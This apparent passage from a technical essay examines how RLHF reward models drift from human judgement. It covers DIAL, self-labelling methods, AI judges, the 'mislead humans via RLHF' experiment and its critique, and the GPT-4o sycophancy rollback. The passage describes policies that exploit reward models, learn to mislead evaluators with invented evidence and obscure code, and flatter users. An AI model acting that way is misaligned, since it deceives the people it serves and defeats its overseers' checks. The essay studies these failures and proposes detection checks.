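Each training step makes a temporary copy of the reward model and adjusts the copy to increase $\mathcal{J}$. It then computes the copy's ordinary loss on the original human comparisons and uses the gradient to update the real reward model. To a first approximation, this favours changes that both fit the human comparisons and separate the scores of new responses.

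Dou and colleagues repeated the process over several rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Human evaluators compared its responses with those of the starting policy on 100 prompts:

| Round | Helpful dialogue: wins / losses | Harmless dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% / 17% | 48% / 20% | 54% / 30% |
| 2 | 65% / 8% | 63% / 9% | 57% / 31% |
| 3 | 69% / 2% | 72% / 6% | 63% / 22% |
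| 4 | 65% / 12% | 68% / 5% | 77% / 16% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% / 19% |

With the old preferences, the policy therefore improved for three rounds in dialogue and four in summarisation. The later declines are small for samples of 100, but GPT-4's ratings fell in the same rounds on all three tasks. In the best rounds, evaluators preferred the policy to one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 67% to 5% on helpful dialogue. The extra rounds of training may explain some of that lead.

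The spread of the scores doesn't show which response people prefer. If people prefer B but the reward model gives B a score of 1 and C a score of 2, raising C to 3 increases $\mathcal{J}$ just as much as lowering B to 0, and both changes make the mistake worse. A narrow spread might also be correct, since good responses can be about equally good. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while people's approval slipped. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

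In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) try to make a reward model represent new responses in the same way as old ones. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, which learns to distinguish labelled old responses from unlabelled new ones. The rest of the network learns to prevent the critic from distinguishing them, while still fitting the human comparisons. If this works, the features that separate good from bad among the old responses should also separate them among the new.

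Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound on the reward model's error:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,K\,W_1$$

$K$ limits how sharply the scores can change between similar responses, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that would turn one distribution of responses into the other. But in training, the method shrinks the distance between the network's internal representations, which can become identical even when people's preferences differ. In the earlier length example, people prefer the longer of two responses up to 200 words and the shorter one beyond that. The network could give old responses of 50 to 150 words the same representations as new ones of 250 to 350 words, matching shortest with shortest and longest with longest. The critic could then no longer distinguish old responses from new ones, and the reward model would fit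 every old comparison but be wrong about every new pair. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar shortcut in a task about fruit and vegetables.

DIAL works best when the standard of judgement stays the same between the labelled and unlabelled data. With ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled ones, it raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When the labelled answers were in English and the unlabelled ones were translations, it often did about as well as a reward model trained on labels in the new language. But when the labels covered short fragments of an argument and the task was scoring whole essays, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.516 to 0.577, less than a fifth of the way to the 0.857 reached by a reward model trained on essay labels.

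DIAL was also applied during reinforcement learning, with the current policy's responses as the new, unlabelled set after every pass through the training data. The task was to answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model. This was a favourable case because what counts as a refusal changes little as a policy trains.

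### Reward models that learn from the policy

Some methods create new preference labels without human annotators. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on the reward model's scores, then has the old and new versions of the policy answer the same prompts. It labels the new version's response as the better one in each pair, because training should have improved the policy, and retrains the reward model on those labels.

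The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4 as the judge. After one policy update, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4%. After one reward-model update and a second policy update, it reached 54.1%. Iterative DPO, which doesn't update the reward model, reached 33.6% after one round and 47.2% after three. Mutual-Taught was therefore already almost five points ahead after the first round, before its reward model had changed. It also selects the best checkpoint, which may explain part of its lead.

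Labelling newer responses as better is only right if the policy is still improving. In the fake-citation example with a moving reference, people would prefer the round-one policy's response to the starting policy's in 67% of pairs where the two differ. Between rounds two and three, the policy gets worse, and people would prefer the newer response in only 37% of such pairs. Labelling every newer response as better would then train the reward model to score fake citations even higher.

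Shi and colleagues add a filter that drops pairs where the old reward model scores the older response much higher. In the example, this makes the labels worse. The reward model mistakenly scores C above B, so the filter removes the pairs in which the new policy wrote B and the old one wrote C. Only 26% of the remaining labels match what people would choose. The experiment had just two policy updates, so it may have ended before any such reversal.

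Ackermann and colleagues tried another method that needs no new human labels as a baseline. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt, a language model groups those that mean the same thing, and a response from the largest group counts as better than one from any other group. Retraining the reward model on these labels led to a worse policy than ordinary training in three of four settings, though they used their own implementation because they found no public one. Like other forms of self-judging, this method mostly rewards what the policy already tends to write.

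The drift can also affect a model that judges the reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model that writes critiques and uses a second model, the scorer, to score them. The scorer becomes miscalibrated as the critiques change during training, so at every iteration the method updates it on one part of the data before using it to score the rest. This limits how long the scorer can be out of date, but the scorer's accuracy still depends on where the labels in the first part come from.

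In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts. They report that a system called URPO often failed to develop a reliable internal judge from its own reward signals alone and needed human preference data. Another approach, APO, trains the reward model against the policy as an opponent, so it learns to score the policy's exploits lower. That might remove exploits that the old human data already show to be bad, but the reward model's score for a new kind of response would still be a guess about whether that response is an exploit or an improvement.

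### AI judges in place of the reward model

A general-purpose language model can replace the reward model altogether, a method Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF. They prompt the language model to rate each response from 1 to 10, then average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4, which they rescale before using it as the reward. The language model isn't trained on the first policy's responses, so it can't become stale the way a reward model does.

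Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting policy 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. On summaries, they also preferred it 60% of the time to a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge's labels. One explanation for this 60% result is that the preferred policy avoided staleness. Another is that the reward model had copied the judge imperfectly, which would have hurt even if the policy had never changed.

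An AI judge can still be wrong about new responses, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its mistakes. The original human data also has little influence on such a judge unless developers put it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried this by adding worked examples, which improved the judge's agreement with people on some tasks but not others. Asking the judge to reason before answering helped consistently. They also trained with human and AI feedback together and saw no improvement over human feedback alone. These experiments used PaLM 2 models from 2023, which are much weaker than current judges, so the results are weak evidence of how far a policy could now train before the judge fails.

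### Sending only some pairs to people

Developers can limit new human labels to the pairs where machine labels are most likely to be wrong. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several rules for choosing pairs. Some methods pick the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. DUO picks pairs with strong disagreement about the reward, and DAP-PER draws the two sides of each pair from different policies to increase the contrast. Scripted teachers supplied the preferences in this line of work, so its results don't show how much human effort the rules would save.

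Suppose a reward model is confident about 80% of pairs and picks the response most people prefer on 90% of those. On the other 20% it is right 55% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 83%. If single annotators, who match the majority 80% of the time, label only the uncertain pairs, overall accuracy rises to 88%. If they label a random 20% of pairs instead, it falls to about 82%, because they often replace labels that were more accurate than their own.

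This saving depends on the reward model's confidence remaining a good guide to its accuracy. If the policy learns an exploit and accuracy on the confident pairs falls to 60%, the same routing gives an overall accuracy of 64%, and the annotators never see the pairs that cause the drop. Disagreement between several reward models may not reveal those pairs either if all the models learned from the same comparisons.

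A safer scheme would also send people a random sample of the confident pairs. With 100 such pairs in each round and several judges per pair, a fall from 90% to 60% would be obvious. The sample has to come from the current policy, so some human labels must be new.

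## When does fresh human data fail to restore anchoring?

Fresh human data fails to restore anchoring if annotators can't see what is wrong with the policy's responses, if the new feedback measures something other than considered judgement, or if the new annotators want different things from the original ones. The agreement rate can rise in all three cases, because a refreshed reward model learns to predict the new labels regardless of their quality. The clearest real-world example is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The best-known experiment on misled evaluators is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

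### Mistakes that annotators miss

The fake-citation example assumed that annotators check citations and therefore give the fake-citation response C a score of −1 and the better response B a score of 1. Suppose that annotators who don't check still give B a score of 1 but give C a score of 2, as the reward model did. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator who checks chooses B over C 88% of the time, and one who doesn't check chooses B 27% of the time. If fewer than about 38% of annotators check, C wins most comparisons, so the refreshed reward model learns the old one's mistake, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce it.

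Repeated refreshes may concentrate such mistakes. When annotators notice a fault, the next reward model penalises it and the policy drops it. Faults they don't notice remain, and training makes them more common if they make a response look better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and another to write Python programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests.

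Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after training |
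|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more correct after training, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. Its wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

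An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so a reward model trained on their judgements would have learned to favour wrong answers. Wen and colleagues didn't train one, so their experiment doesn't directly test whether fresh human data restores anchoring.

A more basic problem is that the experiment's code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

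Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer policy and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gap between reward and correctness didn't appear. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended their original design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They pointed out that popular training software often truncates text, and said that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read it.

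The critique undermines the claim that standard training naturally produces misleading models, at least at the rates in the table. But the human judgements are still evidence of what happens when a policy writes persuasive wrong answers. An annotator reading 250 words a minute would need about 15 minutes for a 5,000-token passage, so a three-minute limit leaves time for about a fifth of it. Production annotators with similar time limits would probably make similar mistakes.

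### Help for annotators

More time, evidence or assistance might let people correctly judge responses they would otherwise misjudge. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's responses. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6% and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. When people replaced the AI only on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Showing those people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

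Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation may defer to the assistant. If that happens, the label is effectively synthetic. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A tool that helps annotators in one round may therefore not help them in the next.

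Having people do more research before they judge an answer doesn't always help either. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned GPT-4 about problems outside their expertise, knowing that it was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand didn't help them overall, although it did help when the model was wrong. In the second study, people checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

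Debate between two models has given better results with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers treat the single adviser as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which an annotator reads a confident, unopposed response.

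A weighted vote among several judges did better still, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but about a third of its judgements were still wrong. Assistance may also become less effective as policies improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques help people find flaws but can also point to flaws that don't exist, and cites experiments in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. These findings support giving annotators evidence and opposing arguments, but not assuming that their labels are then reliable.

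### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

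OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. The explanation is plausible, though, because it takes only simple arithmetic for a second reward to cancel a first. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{primary}} + w_2\, r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

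Suppose also that a flattering response scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 1.5 points higher on the thumbs reward. With only the primary reward and $\beta = 1$, a round of exact training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If each reward gets a weight of one half, the flattering response scores 0.25 points higher overall, and the same round multiplies its odds by 1.28. Ten rounds with a moving reference would multiply them by about 12. The primary reward model hasn't changed, and it still predicts its annotators' preferences as well as before.

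If OpenAI is right, this was dilution in the sense of lost influence, and fresh human feedback helped cause it.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment, and it decided to trust the users and release the model. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

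User feedback still has some value. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and feedback from the wider release helped it recognise the problem within two days. But a thumbs-up mostly records whether a response pleased someone at that moment, which is different from what an annotator judges when comparing two responses for flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

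### Engagement as a training target

Meta's goal was engagement from the start. Nie and colleagues measured its breadth by how regularly people used the characters, and its depth by how much use the characters got from people who used them at all. Because the annotators also judged engagement, fresh comparisons anchor these models to what people find engaging. Those comparisons can't measure whether users would endorse the same replies on reflection or benefit from them.

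Even with that goal, Nie and colleagues kept predictions of user behaviour out of the reward for reinforcement learning. They found that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. People also tend to rate the final answer rather than the useful clarifying question that came before it, so a model trained on the ratings prefers long answers over clarifying questions. They used two of these predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the chat, only to help choose responses for fine-tuning. The annotators' comparisons remained the main reward.

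On user traffic, a reward model scored replies from the version that overused emojis higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal testers' traffic, this win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep both below 65%.

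That limit guards against overoptimisation but not against a poor target. Nie and colleagues count it as an improvement that positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% of replies, but a more flattering model would probably produce the same rise. None of the main response metrics they list measures flattery.

Nie and colleagues also found a fault that new comparisons couldn't have fixed. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't reward emojis. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying earlier turns in the conversations, so the remedy was to clean up the training prompts.

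### Annotators with different preferences

People can also judge carefully, answer the right question and still disagree with the original annotators, and even a moderate disagreement can reverse the policy's behaviour. Suppose that 70% of the original annotators prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, while only 40% of a new group do. A reward model trained on the original group's comparisons scores the direct answer 0.85 points higher. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either, a round of exact training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it write the direct answer nearly every time. Training the reward model on equal numbers of old and new comparisons lowers this to 88% of the time, and training it on only the new ones lowers it to 2%.

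Ordinary disagreement within a group does less harm. In the three-annotator experiment by Nie and colleagues, the reward model did about equally well on pairs on which all three annotators agreed, whether it was trained with or without conflicting labels.

Political and factual beliefs are one likely source of differences between groups. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 because earlier work on debate had neglected how prior beliefs affect judgement. After debates, these people judged factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The models' higher accuracy doesn't show that they reproduce people's preferences where there is no correct answer, so it isn't enough reason to replace a varied group of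 annotators with imitations.

The mix of judges can also affect group decisions. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. A new annotation vendor that has workers discuss difficult pairs could therefore produce different labels from one that has them vote separately, even if both hire similar people.

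### Annotators who use language models

Some "human" labels may come from a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers that a language model seemed to have written. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work (64% each).

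The survey concerned written answers, so it doesn't show how often this happens with preference labels. But a click on the better of two responses has no writing style to examine, which leaves speed as the main clue. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes the problem as especially serious for preference labelling, because human judgement is the standard for that task.

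Labels that annotators copy from a chatbot can do more damage than labels they pick at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that without monitoring, tired or inexpert annotators may answer at random to save effort. Suppose 70% of people prefer B to C. If 30% of annotators answer at random, B still wins 64% of the comparisons. If the same 30% copy a chatbot that always chooses C, B wins only 49%, and the refreshed reward model learns to score C higher. Annotators who copy similar chatbots make the same errors, so hiring more of them doesn't correct the result.

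### Restoring the original anchor or replacing it

A refresh that changes the preferences behind the reward could be a failure or a correction, depending on what the anchor is for. One view is that the original judgements should act as a safeguard, because the developer has examined them and knows who made them and under what instructions. Without a fixed standard, small changes can add up unnoticed. If each refresh shifts people's choices by 3 percentage points, a check on 400 pairs, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, will usually miss it. Ten such shifts in the same direction add up to 30 points.

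The policy may also influence the people who judge it. Users who talk to a flattering chatbot every day may come to expect flattery, and their fresh feedback would then reward it. A standard that predates the chatbot doesn't have this problem, and it can be a written document instead of a dataset. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy while users were giving the new model good ratings.

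The opposing view is that anchoring exists to keep training responsive to people, who can change their minds for good reasons. The original annotators had no special authority. Some were probably tired or badly instructed, and they never saw what later models could do. Training a model to follow one of their choices helps no one if nobody today would defend that choice. Meta revised its guidelines because it had learned something about emojis, and holding later models to the old ones would have preserved a mistake.

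The case for responsiveness is stronger for deciding what training should reward, but a developer who trains on present judgements can still use the original comparisons to measure how far the standard has moved. If the change follows from a new guideline, or if people still endorse it when they have more time and better evidence, it is probably a correction. If it disappears when annotators look more carefully, the new data reflects poor judgement. If it came with a new vendor and nobody can explain it, the developer should find the cause before training on the new data.

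### Checks for each failure

To find out whether annotators are missing mistakes, a developer can ask experts with no time limit to identify wrong responses from the current policy, then mix these into the usual annotation work and record how many the annotators approve. With 100 wrong responses in each round, a rise in the approval rate from 41% to 65%, like the one in the table, would be about 3.5 times its standard error. Each round needs new wrong responses because annotators may easily spot an early model's clumsy mistakes but still miss a later model's polished ones.

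The most useful pairs for testing a new type of feedback are those on which it disagrees with the main reward. Careful annotators can judge a sample of these pairs to show which signal is closer to considered judgement. Comparison with a training run that omits the new signal would show how much the signal changes the policy. The developer also needs direct tests for behaviour that neither signal measures, as OpenAI learned with sycophancy.

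Relabelling original comparisons, which can reveal why a reward model has aged, can also reveal a change in preferences if new annotators do it on a held-out set. If half of them follow the original instructions and half the current ones, the results separate a change in people from a change in guidelines. Suppose a share $p$ of the original group and a share $q$ of the new group choose the first response in a pair. One label from each group matches with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which is lower than the match rate between two labels from the original group by

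$$(p - q)(2p - 1)$$

In the example of direct and cautious answers, the match rate falls from 58% to 46%. But if the original annotators were evenly split, $2p - 1$ is zero and the match rate stays at 50%, even if every new annotator chooses the same response. For those pairs, the developer has to compare vote shares instead, which takes several labels per pair from each group.

The developer can detect copying from a chatbot in a similar way, by asking several popular chatbots to judge the same pairs and looking at the pairs where most annotators disagree with them. On those pairs, an annotator who judges for themselves will often side with the other people, while one who copies will side with a chatbot. This works only if most annotators judge for themselves. If most of them copy, the majority will agree with the chatbots, and few pairs will be left to reveal the copying.
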